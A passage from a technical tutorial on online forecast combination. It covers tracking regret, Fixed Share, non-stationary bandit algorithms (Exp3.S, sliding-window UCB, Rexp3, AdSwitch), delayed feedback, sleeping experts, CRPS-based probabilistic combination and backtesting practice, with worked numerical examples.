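The best α is S/(T − 1), the fraction of steps between rounds at which the best member changes. For ten members, 1,000 rounds and five changes, α is 0.005, the expression in brackets is 45.3 and the best η is 0.60, which gives a bound of 150. This η is more than four times the 0.136 that suits a fixed best member, because the forecaster has to learn a new ranking about every 170 rounds.

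| Changes | Bound if the dates are known | Fixed Share's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 1 | 48 | 79 |
| 5 | 83 | 150 |
| 20 | 155 | 271 |
| 50 | 242 | 397 |

In the 600-day example, the bound for one change is 54, so Fixed Share loses at most 144, while exponential weights may lose 248. With the settings that give this bound, B has the largest weight less than a month after A begins to fail.

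Averaging the forecasts under squared error removes the term ηT/8, as it does for exponential weights. With forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, η = 1/2 gives a bound of 91 for five changes. Over 10,000 rounds with the same five changes, this bound rises only to 114, while the general bound rises to 533. For losses between 0 and 1, Herbster and Warmuth also have a version whose extra loss doesn't depend on T. It grows like S ln K + S ln(L/S), where L is the total loss of the best sequence with S changes.

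All these bounds assume that changes are rare, and few forecasters can expect them to stop. If the best member changes once every 200 rounds forever, S grows in proportion to T. The general bound then settles at about 0.15 per round, and a longer record doesn't improve it further.

### Choosing the sharing rate

S is usually unknown, but a moderately wrong guess isn't disastrous. If the forecaster sets α and η for five changes in 1,000 rounds and none occurs, the regret bound is 87, compared with 34 for a correct guess. If 20 occur, it is 340, compared with 271.

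A forecaster who doesn't want to guess α can run several copies of Fixed Share with different values of α and combine them by exponential weights, as if each copy were a member. With ten copies, the combination's total loss exceeds that of the best copy by at most 34 over 1,000 rounds. Under squared error, the excess is at most 4.6 however long the run, so the method protects against a poor choice of α with little added loss.

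Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* describes another way to tune α automatically, with memory proportional to KT. *Data Dependent Regret Guarantees Against General Comparators for Full or Bandit Feedback* (Gokcesu and Gokcesu, 2023) presents an algorithm that needs no advance knowledge of the losses, not even their range, and can compete with switching sequences under full or bandit feedback.

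### Guarantees for every stretch of time

A bound on total tracking regret allows a forecaster to do badly for a month and make up for it in other months. A forecaster who is judged month by month needs a bound on the regret within each month, measured against that month's best member.

Plain *adaptive regret* is the largest regret over any stretch of the run. *Online Learning* points out that its worst case over T rounds is at least of order √T, so a bound on it guarantees nothing for stretches shorter than about √T rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, for example, a bound of 100 allows the forecaster to lose 1 in every round for 100 rounds while the best member loses 0.

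Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, therefore define *strongly adaptive regret* separately for each length τ:

$$\max_{s}\Big[\sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1}\hat\ell_t-\min_i\sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1}\ell_{i,t}\Big].$$

They call an algorithm strongly adaptive if, for every τ, this is within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret for a run of τ rounds. Their algorithm, Strongly Adaptive Online Learner (SAOL), works as follows:

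1. Divide time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and start a fresh copy of a method such as exponential weights at the beginning of each block. In round 10, for example, the active copies cover round 10, rounds 10 to 11, rounds 8 to 11 and rounds 8 to 15.
2. Give each new copy an initial weight of $\eta_I=\min\{1/2,1/\sqrt{|I|}\}$, where |I| is the length of its block.
3. In each round, draw one of the active copies according to the weights and follow it.
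4. Multiply each copy's weight by $1+\eta_I r$, where r is SAOL's expected loss minus the copy's loss.

Only about log₂ T copies are active at a time, so the computation per round grows slowly with T. Any stretch of rounds can be split into blocks whose lengths shrink by at least half with each step towards either end, so the longest blocks dominate the total regret.

Strong adaptivity also gives a tracking guarantee. The best sequence of members divides the run into S + 1 stretches with one member each. Adding up the regret bounds for those stretches gives a tracking regret bound of order $\sqrt{(S+1)T}$, multiplied by $\sqrt{\ln K} + \ln T$, and SAOL doesn't need to take S as an input.

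The constants in the theorem are very large. For a stretch $I$ that ends at round $s$, the regret bound includes $40\log_2(s+1)\sqrt{|I|}$, where $|I|$ is the length of the stretch. With ten members, the full bound is smaller than $|I|$ only for stretches of more than about 640,000 rounds, or 37 years of half-hourly forecasts. The theorem shows that one algorithm can handle every length at the best rate, but the bound is too large to give a useful guarantee for an ordinary run.

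Fixed Share offers a more useful guarantee to a forecaster who can name the longest stretch that matters. If that length is τ, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that suitably tuned Fixed Share has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\Big(\ln K+\tau\,h(1/\tau)\Big)},\qquad h(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x),$$

on every stretch of up to τ rounds. For ten members, this is 10 for any 30 days, 20 for any 100 days and 41 for any 365 days. A forecaster who started exponential weights afresh at the beginning of a known 30-day period would have a bound of 5.9, so protecting every such period less than doubles it.

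The same theorem covers *discounted regret*, which counts recent rounds more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rounds have a total weight of about 100, and Fixed Share's discounted regret is at most 20. This bound doesn't improve with a longer run, because the total weight stops growing.

### Why bandit feedback rules this out

Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm with bandit feedback can be strongly adaptive. Suppose A loses 0.5 in every round and B loses 1. A forecaster whose expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 10 can pick B at most 20 times on average. If we divide the run into 40 stretches of 250 rounds, then in at least one stretch the forecaster picks B at most 0.5 times on average, so it has at least a 50% chance of never picking B in that stretch.

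Suppose B loses 0 throughout that stretch. A forecaster who doesn't pick B sees the same losses as before, so it stays with A and loses 125 more than B does. The expected regret on the stretch is therefore at least 62, a quarter of its length. A forecaster can shorten the stretches in which it doesn't observe B only by picking B more often, and each extra pick adds 0.5 to its loss while B is poor.

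The same trade-off limits the total regret. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) study noisy losses whose distributions change only twice, with a poor member becoming the best between the two changes. They prove that the expected regret is then at least of order T/R, where R is the forecaster's expected regret when nothing changes. If R grows only like ln T, as it does for UCB1, some pair of changes makes the regret grow at least like T/ln T, which is almost proportional to T. The regret with changes and the regret without them therefore can't both grow more slowly than √T.

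For a forecaster who expects drift, the improvement from √T to logarithmic regret therefore has a drawback. It comes from rarely checking the poor members, so the forecaster can be slow to notice when one of them improves.

Strong adaptivity becomes possible when the forecaster can observe one extra loss per round. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that follows one member and observes the loss of another without using its forecast. With high probability, its regret on every stretch I is at most $\sqrt{K|I|}$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm has the same guarantee but needs memory proportional to K, while the new one needs memory that grows only like a power of ln(KT). This saving could matter for thousands of members but hardly for ten. For an agency that can run two models a day,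 the second run makes this kind of guarantee possible.

### Exp3.S

Exp3.S is Exp3 with the extra step of Fixed Share, which returns a little weight to every member after each update. The original version, like that of Exp3, uses rewards and adds uniform draws. When the forecaster knows T and S, Garivier and Moulines give its regret bound as

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{KT\,(S\ln(KT)+e)}.$$

For ten members, 1,000 rounds and five changes, the bound is about 1,830. Regret can't exceed 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. It falls below T, the maximum possible regret, only after about 3,800 rounds, which is more than ten years of daily forecasts, and only if the best member still changes just five times. With the settings recommended for 1,000 rounds, the forecaster also draws a member uniformly at random in 53% of rounds, so it uses what it has learned in fewer than half of them.

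The original analysis is partly responsible for the problem. Putting estimated losses into the Fixed Share proof, as for Exp3, gives a bound of $\sqrt{2KTC}$, where C is the bracketed expression in the Fixed Share bound. With C = 45.3, this is 952, only just below T, so a forecaster with bandit feedback gets almost no useful guarantee from either version in a run of this size. The corresponding bound for full information is 150.

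### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

UCB1 is slow to leave a long-standing favourite because its averages include the whole record. Garivier and Moulines analyse two ways of shortening that record. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds and picks the member with the lowest value of

$$\bar\ell_i(\tau)-\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln\min(t,\tau)}{n_i(\tau)}},$$

where $\bar\ell_i(\tau)$ is the member's average loss in the window, $n_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the forecaster picked it there, and ξ is slightly above 1/2. A neglected member's count falls as old picks leave the window, which raises its bonus until the forecaster tries it again.

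Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB, which multiplies the weight of every past observation by β in each round. It uses these weights to compute each member's average loss and count $n_i(\beta)$. The bonus is $2\sqrt{\xi\ln n(\beta)/n_i(\beta)}$, where $n(\beta)$ is the sum of the discounted counts.

For losses between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines recommend

$$\tau=2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{S}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta=1-\frac14\sqrt{\frac ST}.$$

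If the gaps between members stay fixed, the regret grows like $\sqrt{ST\ln T}$ for sliding-window UCB and $\sqrt{ST}\,\ln T$ for discounted UCB. Here S counts every change in any member's loss distribution, so a winter that raises all members' losses equally adds to S even though the best member stays the same. The count of changes used for Fixed Share and Exp3.S need not include it.

With 1,000 rounds and five changes, the sliding window is 74 rounds long. If ten members are picked equally often, each has about seven observations in the window and a bonus of about 0.54. Discounted UCB has a memory of 57 rounds and a bonus of about 1.2, which exceeds the range of the losses. Neither method could tell ten ordinary forecast models apart under these conditions. Even if the gap between members is 0.5, the sliding-window theorem's upper bound on picks of one poor member is about 1,100, more than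 the number of rounds.

The methods do better in simulations with fewer members. In one 10,000-round test by Garivier and Moulines, three members had average rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third member's average was 0.9 from round 3,000 to round 5,000. UCB1 switched quickly to the third member when it improved but took a very long time to switch back afterwards. Both modified versions recovered much sooner than UCB1 and Exp3.S. But the researchers had tuned the modified versions for the length of the run and the number of changes, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

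Another test had two members, one with a steady average reward of 0.5 and the other with an average that moved smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9. The modified UCB methods again had the lowest regret, with little difference between them. This is encouraging for forecasting with seasonal errors, although a swing of 0.8 is much larger than most forecasters will see.

### Gradual change and Rexp3

Counting changes makes little sense if the members improve or deteriorate a little every day. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead limit the total movement of the members' expected losses. Their *variation budget* V satisfies

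$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i|\mu_{i,t+1}-\mu_{i,t}|\;\le\;V,$$

where $\mu_{i,t}$ is member i's expected loss in round t. A member whose expected loss rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and then returns to 0.3 uses up a budget of 1, whether it moves in two jumps or over several years. The benchmark is the member with the lowest expected loss in each round.

Rexp3 restarts Exp3 at regular intervals. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) explains the restarts as a trade-off between forgetting and remembering. Old observations reduce the noise in the estimates but may no longer be relevant.

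A short calculation shows how to choose the block length B. Within each block, Exp3 trails the best single member by at most $\sqrt{2BK\ln K}$. That member can in turn trail the best member of any round by at most twice the variation within the block, because it was itself the best at some point in the block. Adding this up over all the blocks gives

$$\frac TB\sqrt{2BK\ln K}+2VB.$$

The best block length B grows like $(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the regret then grows like $(VK\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For ten members, 1,000 rounds and V = 1, the best block length is about 142 rounds and the regret bound is 854. With V = 2, the bound exceeds 1,000.

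Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than the factor that depends on ln K. In their hard case, each block of B rounds has one slightly better member, chosen at random and independently of earlier blocks. As in the lower bound for Exp3, the forecaster can easily miss an advantage of order $\sqrt{K/B}$ within a block, so its regret grows by about that much in every round. The budget allows blocks of length $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and multiplying the advantage by T gives a regret of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This regret grows in proportion to T if V does.

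A forecaster can also set the discount factor β in discounted UCB from a variation budget V. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) uses $\beta = 1-K^{-1/3}(T/V)^{-2/3}$. In the example with V = 1, this gives a memory of about 215 rounds, almost four times as long as for five abrupt changes. The right memory therefore depends heavily on the kind of drift the forecaster expects.

These results are consistent with the regret of order $V_T$ that an implicit update can achieve with full information. Campolongo and Orabona explain that the feedback is different, since the forecaster in the harder problem sees only noisy values. The budget $V$ also excludes random noise, whereas $V_T$ includes it as change, so $V_T$ is usually much larger than $V$ for ordinary forecast errors.

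### When the amount of drift is unknown

Exp3.S, Rexp3 and the modified UCB methods all need S or V in advance. If S is unknown, earlier Exp3.S-type methods guarantee a regret of order $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is a factor of √S worse than with S known. Gokcesu and Kozat claim to remove this factor without knowing S or T in *An Online Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. Their algorithm combines several weight-sharing schemes tuned for different numbers of changes, much like the copies of Fixed Share above. It assumes nothing about how the losses arise, and its computation per round is proportional to K log T.

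*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced AdSwitch, the first algorithm for random losses that has a nearly optimal regret bound and doesn't require the number of changes in advance. AdSwitch restarts when it detects a change. The difficulty is deciding how often to check members that seem poor.

Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain the solution in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information*. Detecting a change of size d takes on the order of 1/d² picks, so a change of 0.5 might take 4 picks and a change of 0.125 might take 64. A poor member matters only if it improves by more than its current gap to the best member, so the forecaster can ignore smaller changes. AdSwitch starts checks for a change of size d at random, with probability proportional to d, and then picks the member until it has enough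 observations to detect a change of that size. Making these picks close together, instead of scattering them at random, is an important part of the method.

The regret is of order $\sqrt{KST}$, up to logarithmic factors. A later analysis showed that the same algorithm also achieves the best rate for gradual change, $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{KT}$, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which kind of drift to expect.

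Wei and Luo's MASTER, from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), turns an existing method into one that adapts to drift. In the bandit case, it runs copies of UCB1 over several time scales and restarts when their results suggest that the losses have changed.

These guarantees describe very long runs. Gerogiannis (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proves that MASTER's test for change never triggers for practical values of T, so MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. MASTER's regret bound also exceeds the largest possible regret until T is unreasonably large. In simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, MASTER and random restarts consistently did worse than methods that use quickest change detection, a family of statistical tests designed to signal a change soon after it happens while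 limiting false alarms.

A forecaster with bandit feedback and a few thousand rounds is therefore likely to gain more from a good change detector than from a method with the best theoretical rate. If the forecaster has full information, it can use Fixed Share, which is simple and has informative bounds for runs of this length.

### The methods compared

The rates below leave out constants, and those for SAOL, AdSwitch, MASTER and the algorithm of Gokcesu and Kozat also leave out some or all logarithmic factors. S is at least 1.

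| Method | Feedback | Kind of drift | Must know in advance | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights with regular restarts | Full | Best member changes S times | T and S | $(S\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Fixed Share | Full | Best member changes S times | T and S | $\sqrt{ST\ln(KT/S)}$ |
| Fixed Share, squared error | Full | Best member changes S times | T, S and the range of the errors | $S\ln(KT/S)$ |
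| SAOL | Full | Any, with a guarantee for every stretch | Range of the losses | $\sqrt{ST}$ |
| Exp3.S | Bandit | Best member changes S times | T and S | $\sqrt{KST\ln(KT)}$ |
| Algorithm of Gokcesu and Kozat | Bandit | Best member changes S times | Range of the losses | $\sqrt{KST}$ |
| Sliding-window UCB | Bandit | Loss distributions change S times | T and S | $\sqrt{ST\ln T}$ for fixed K and gaps |
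| Discounted UCB | Bandit | Loss distributions change S times | T and S | $\sqrt{ST}\,\ln T$ for fixed K and gaps |
| Rexp3 | Bandit | Expected losses move by at most V in total | T and V | $(VK\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| AdSwitch | Bandit | Abrupt or gradual | Neither S nor V | The smaller of $\sqrt{KST}$ and $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{KT}$ |
| MASTER | Bandit | Abrupt or gradual | Neither S nor V | Best possible order, but only in extremely long runs |

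## Running the method on real forecasts: scale, delay, missing members and checks

The regret bounds so far assume that losses have a known range, that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, and that the same members forecast in every round. Real forecasts often violate all three assumptions. Most of the remedies are simple, but each either increases regret or narrows what the guarantee covers.

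### Putting losses on a usable scale

Squared errors in megawatts don't lie between 0 and 1, and nobody knows in advance how large the largest one will be. A tempting fix is to rescale the losses every day so that the best member gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Suppose A and B forecast for ten days:

| | Loss on each of six ordinary days | Loss on each of four bad days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, actual loss | 0.1 | 4 | 16.6 |
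| B, actual loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| A, rescaled daily | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B, rescaled daily | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A now looks better, even though its actual loss was more than eight times B's. With two members, daily rescaling only counts how often each one wins, so low regret on the rescaled losses does not guarantee low regret on the actual ones.

Dividing every loss by the same constant, fixed before the run, does not change the members' ranking. But a constant large enough for the worst possible error makes the learning rate far too low. In Devaine and colleagues' Slovak electricity data, consumption reached 1,020 MW, so a squared error could in principle be about a million, but the members' typical squared error was about 1,000. The theoretical learning rate for exponential weights was about one-fiftieth of the best fixed rate in hindsight.

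On the French data, the theoretical rate was of order $10^{-6}$, and the weights hardly changed. The root mean squared error was 0.724 GW, the same as for the plain average. With the gradient trick, rates between 0.02 and 2 reduced the error to between 0.63 and 0.64 GW.

A forecaster can instead estimate the range from past data and cap any loss above it. In the ten-day example, any cap above 0.35 still leaves B ahead. With a cap, the guarantee covers only the capped losses, so a disastrous forecast counts no more than one that just reaches the cap. AdaHedge and the self-tuning version of BOA avoid the problem by learning the scale of the losses as they run.

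Like C in passive-aggressive updates, η depends on the units. For squared error, switching from gigawatts to megawatts means dividing it by a million.

Scale matters even more when several series share one set of weights. The metaforecast tutorial fits shared weights to 1,428 monthly series. In one month of the series M1, a member forecast 5,384 and the outcome was 1,680. Errors in the series M1000 are typically below 100, on values around 4,600. With raw squared errors, that one month of M1 would outweigh more than a thousand months of M1000. Dividing each series by its own typical error from the training period prevents this. It also avoids the fault of daily rescaling, because the divisor stays the same from round to round.

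### Outcomes that arrive late

A forecaster has to wait seven days to score a seven-day forecast. By then, someone who forecasts daily has issued six more without knowing how the first turned out. In general, feedback on a forecast made h rounds ahead arrives h − 1 rounds later than in the standard protocol.

Weinberger and Ordentlich proposed a remedy in 2002, which is to run h independent copies of the algorithm in rotation. With h = 7, one copy makes the forecasts in rounds 1, 8, 15 and so on, another makes those in rounds 2, 9, 16 and so on. Each copy knows the outcome of its last forecast before it makes the next one, so its ordinary regret bound applies. Each copy runs for T/h rounds, and adding up the h bounds for exponential weights gives

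$$h\sqrt{\frac{(T/h)\ln K}{2}}=\sqrt h\,\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}.$$

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends the result to bandit feedback and irregular delays. Exp3's bound also grows by a factor of √h, to $\sqrt{2hTK\ln K}$. If delays vary, the forecaster uses any copy that isn't waiting for an outcome and starts a new one when all are waiting.

With full information, no algorithm can avoid the factor √h in the worst case. If the losses change only once every h rounds, the forecaster learns nothing about a block of h rounds until the block ends. This is equivalent to a game of T/h rounds with losses h times as large. The argument fails under bandit feedback, because the forecaster can learn more about a block by picking different members within it. In 2013, Joulani and colleagues didn't know whether their bandit bound was the best possible.

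Separate copies learn slowly. With daily forecasts seven days ahead, the copy that forecasts on Mondays never learns from a Tuesday. A simpler option is to run one copy of exponential weights and update it whenever an outcome arrives. Its weights then lack the latest h − 1 rounds of losses. One round of losses can change the weighted average loss by at most η/4, so the regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}+\frac{\eta(h-1)T}{4},$$

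which is $\sqrt{(2h-1)T\ln K/2}$ at the best learning rate. The table shows the bounds for ten members and 1,000 rounds.

| Method | One round ahead | Seven rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, rotating copies | 34 | 90 |
| Exponential weights, one copy | 34 | 122 |
| Exp3, rotating copies | 215 | 568 |

The single copy has the weaker guarantee, but it learns from seven times as many outcomes as each rotating copy, and that difference may well matter more in practice. For squared error between 0 and 1, using rotating copies multiplies the constant bound of 4.6 by h itself, giving 32.

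Delay adds much less regret if each member's losses vary independently around a stable average. Joulani and colleagues prove that UCB1 can use whatever results have arrived, and that its regret bound grows only by the sum over members of the gap $\Delta_i$ times the largest number of results still missing for that member. For ten members, with a gap of 0.1 for all but the best, and forecasts seven rounds ahead, the bound grows by at most 5.4.

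*Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) shows how to avoid separate copies by guessing the missing losses, for example by reusing the latest known ones. Good guesses reduce regret. The method was designed for subseasonal weather forecasts, which look several weeks ahead. One version, DORM+, needs no tuning.

Some forecasters issue forecasts in batches. At noon, the French electricity company EDF needs forecasts for the next 48 half-hours. Devaine and colleagues update the weights once a day, so the weights miss at most 47 losses that half-hourly updates would have used. Their version of Fixed Share did clearly better than the best fixed combination from noon to 21:00, but slightly worse from 6:00 to noon, when the weights were oldest. They suggest an extra update around midnight would probably help.

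### Members that sometimes don't forecast

In the French data, 12 of the 24 members don't forecast in summer. They differ only in how they treat heating, so in summer they would duplicate other members. Eight more are inactive around public holidays and at other times when their developers expect them to do badly. Researchers call such members "specialists" or "sleeping experts".

If a missing forecast is recorded as zero loss, a member can lower its total loss by not forecasting. If it is recorded as the maximum loss, a model that runs only in winter is penalized for every summer day. Averaging each member's loss over only the days it forecasts makes members that skip difficult days look better than they are, as in the Slovak data.

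The specialist method compares each member with the ensemble only on the days when that member was active. If $A_t$ is the set of active members in round t, the forecaster divides each active member's weight by the total weight of $A_t$ and combines their forecasts. After the outcome, each active member's weight becomes

$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}\;\frac{\sum_{j\in A_t}w_{j,t}}{\sum_{j\in A_t}w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{j,t}}},$$

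and inactive members keep their weights.

Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C is inactive. The forecaster uses weights of 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. If A then loses 0.8 and B loses 0.2, with η = 1, their stored weights become 0.38 and 0.42. These still add up to 0.8, and C returns with its weight of 0.2 unchanged.

Devaine and colleagues prove a bound for this method with Hoeffding's lemma. For losses between 0 and 1, each round in which member i is active satisfies

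$$\hat\ell_t-\ell_{i,t}\;\le\;\frac1\eta\ln\frac{w_{i,t+1}}{w_{i,t}}+\frac\eta8.$$

Member $i$'s weight starts at $1/K$, can't exceed 1 and doesn't change while the member is inactive. Summing over the rounds therefore gives a regret of at most $\ln K/\eta+\eta T_i/8$, where $T_i$ is the number of rounds in which the member was active.

The bound is weak for members that are rarely active. With ten members and the learning rate set for 1,000 rounds, it is 34 for a member that is always active and 18 for one that is active in only 50 rounds, so the ensemble's loss could exceed the latter's by an average of 0.36 per active round. Giving each member its own learning rate improves the bound, but Devaine and colleagues found no gain in practice.

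Passive-aggressive updates can handle missing members in a similar way. If the forecaster subtracts the active members' average from every forecast, it can enter a zero for each inactive member. The update changes each weight in proportion to that member's entry, so an inactive member's weight stays the same.

When an ensemble has near-duplicate members, equal starting weights favour the type of model with the most versions. The French ensemble has 15 versions of one model, 8 of another and one of a third. Devaine and colleagues also tried giving each type a third of the starting weight. This raises the regret bound by about 9%, because the smallest starting weight falls from 1/24 to 1/45. With each method at its best learning rate, the change reduced the error of exponential weights from 0.718 to 0.684 GW. With the gradient trick, the starting weights made almost no difference.

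### Members that retrain

Most forecasting models change over time as their developers retrain them on new data or replace part of the code, so an "arm" is a name for a series of different models. The bounds for exponential weights and Exp3 still hold, because they compare the ensemble with the forecasts issued under that name. UCB1's guarantee fails if retraining changes the member's average loss.

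Even where the bound holds, a member's old record may be misleading after a major upgrade, because a large total loss from its first year will keep its weight low however good the new version is. The forecaster can enter the new version as a separate member that was inactive until the upgrade, with a starting weight reserved for it. Fixed Share also lets an upgraded member regain weight, even if the forecaster doesn't know about the upgrade.

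Another option is to run the new version on past dates and score those forecasts. This gives it a long record immediately, but the record is too favourable if the model trained on the same outcomes. Dhanuka and colleagues avoid this by starting their data in 2019, because one of their weather models trained on data up to 2018.

The metaforecast tutorial uses a common compromise. It learns the weights from cross-validation forecasts, where the models predict months they haven't trained on. It then retrains all seven models on the full training data and applies the old weights. This is reasonable if the extra data improves all the models by a similar amount, but a model that improves more than the others will get too little weight.

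### Combining probability forecasts

Many members forecast a probability distribution instead of a single number. To compare them, the forecaster needs a proper score, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast matches the distribution the outcome is drawn from. A score without this property can give an overconfident forecast a lower expected loss than the correct one.

The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability or density that the member gave to the outcome. It penalizes overconfidence severely. With η = 1, a member that gave the outcome a probability of 0.001 loses 99% of its weight relative to a member that gave it 0.1. A member that gave it zero loses all its weight permanently. Mixing a small uniform probability into every member's forecast prevents this but makes good forecasts slightly less sharp.

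The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less extreme. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, the score for outcome y is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx,$$

where the second term is 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. It has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

CRPS is an integral of squared errors, so it also allows constant regret. If outcomes lie between a and b, Vovk's nonlinear formula works with η = 2/(b − a), a rate that Dhanuka and colleagues also use. Its regret against the best of K members is then at most (b − a)(ln K)/2. For ten members and a temperature range of 40 °C, the bound is 46 °C in total, or 0.037 °C per day over 1,250 days. The ordinary weighted average of the distributions has a bound four times as high. *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked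 Probability Score* (2019) adapts this approach to specialist members by combining only the active ones.

There are two common ways to average distributions. Suppose one member's forecast is a normal distribution around 15 °C and another's is around 25 °C, both with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Averaging their probabilities gives two separate peaks and a standard deviation of 5.1 °C. Averaging their quantiles gives a single peak at 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the members disagree because either could be right, averaging the quantiles produces a confident forecast of a temperature that is unlikely under both members' distributions.

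Quantile averaging has an advantage when members are good at different things. The loss for a forecast q of the p-quantile is

$$\text{QL}_p(q,y)=\big(\mathbf 1\{y<q\}-p\big)(q-y).$$

For a 90% quantile forecast of 20 °C, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if the outcome is 25 °C and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if it is 15 °C. CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all quantile levels p between 0 and 1, so the forecaster can lower it by improving each quantile separately.

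In *CRPS Learning*, Berrisch and Ziel (2021) give each quantile its own set of weights, so one member can dominate the middle of the distribution and another the tails. In hindsight, the best quantile-specific weights are never worse than the best shared weights, and they are better whenever the ideal weights differ between quantiles. Quantile loss isn't exp-concave, so they use BOA, which can still learn quickly under suitable conditions on the outcomes.

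Weighting each quantile separately can produce impossible forecasts. Suppose A's 50% and 60% quantiles are 20 and 21 °C, and B's are 24 and 25 °C. If A has a weight of 0.2 for the 50% quantile and 0.8 for the 60% quantile, and B has the rest, the combined quantiles are 23.2 and 21.8 °C, so the 50% quantile is higher than the 60% quantile. Sorting them fixes this and, as Berrisch and Ziel note, never increases the total quantile loss.

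The weights are also noisier, especially in the tails. In 250 days, only two or three outcomes should fall below a correct 1% quantile. Berrisch and Ziel therefore smooth each member's weights across neighbouring quantiles. In simulations with two members, separate weights did better than common ones once there was enough data, and smoothing improved the separate weights at every sample size tested.

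Smoothing the weights and gradually discounting old losses may improve forecasts only slightly. In a simulation where the ideal weights changed over time, doing both reduced the average CRPS by less than 1%, from 0.2956 with separate weights to 0.2930. Discounting must apply to every quantity the algorithm carries forward from past steps, which for BOA includes the regret and the estimates of the range and variance.

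*Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) applies the idea to electricity prices. *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023) does the same and examines whether a lower CRPS leads to better bids in the electricity market. A forecaster whose users care about one decision should check the result of that decision as well as the score.

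### A backtest in eight steps

A backtest replays past forecasts as if they were new, to estimate how well an ensemble would have done. The main danger is using information that wasn't available when the forecasts were made.

1. Put the forecasts in time order. For each one, record when the member issued it, what time it was for and when the outcome became known. If agencies later revise the outcome, as they do with GDP, keep the first published value too.
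2. Divide the record into training, validation and test stretches, in that order and without shuffling. In their simulations, Boussioux, Mao and Bertsimas use 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 rounds.
3. Replay the validation stretch one round at a time. Issue the combined forecast first, then update the weights with any outcomes that have become known. For a 24-hour forecast of a cyclone's strength, for example, Boussioux, Mao and Bertsimas use only measurements available when the forecast was issued.
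4. Choose η, the window length, C and any other settings by their loss on the validation stretch. Try values that differ by factors of two or ten, and extend the range if the best value is at either end.
5. Run the chosen method once on the test stretch. Carry over the weights and past errors from the validation stretch instead of starting again.
6. Score the benchmarks on exactly the same rounds. Include the plain average and the member that did best in validation, both of which a forecaster could really have used. Add the best member and the best fixed combination in hindsight as reference points.
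7. Plot the cumulative regret against each benchmark.
8. Break the errors down by season, hour and lead time, and look at the largest ones separately. A good average can hide a method that fails every winter morning.

The settings can also keep changing after step 4. Devaine and colleagues run many copies with different learning rates and always use the copy with the lowest total loss so far. On the French data, this gave an error of 0.640 GW, compared with 0.629 GW for the best fixed rate in hindsight. This approach has no regret guarantee, whereas combining the copies by exponential weights does.

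Validation can't prepare a method for a kind of change that hasn't happened yet. If the best member stays the same throughout the validation stretch, the forecaster will probably choose a low learning rate or a long window, and the ensemble will react slowly to a change in the test stretch. A validation stretch should therefore include at least one change of the kind the forecaster expects.

To backtest Exp3 or UCB1, the forecaster can hide the losses of the members the algorithm didn't choose. Exp3 needs many runs with different random draws. A simple replay isn't possible if the record contains only the losses of members chosen by an earlier system.

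### Reading the regret plot and testing the code

A plot of cumulative regret can show a slow reaction that the final regret hides. In the six-day example, exponential weights with η = 1 finished with a regret of 0.34 against B. Its cumulative regret fell to −0.77 by day 3, while A was doing well, and then rose by 1.11 over the next three days because the weights reacted slowly to A's decline.

A line that rises at a constant slope means the ensemble is losing to the benchmark by the same amount each round. A sudden rise that levels off suggests that the best member changed and the weights then adapted. A falling line means the ensemble is beating the benchmark.

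A few tests can find programming errors before the backtest begins:

- Run the code on the six-day example. Exponential weights with η = 1 should have a total loss of 2.64.
- Add the same number to every member's loss in one round. The weights from exponential weights shouldn't change.
- Check the regret bound. With full information and losses between 0 and 1, exponential weights can't exceed it in any run, so a higher regret means that there is a mistake in the code or the data.
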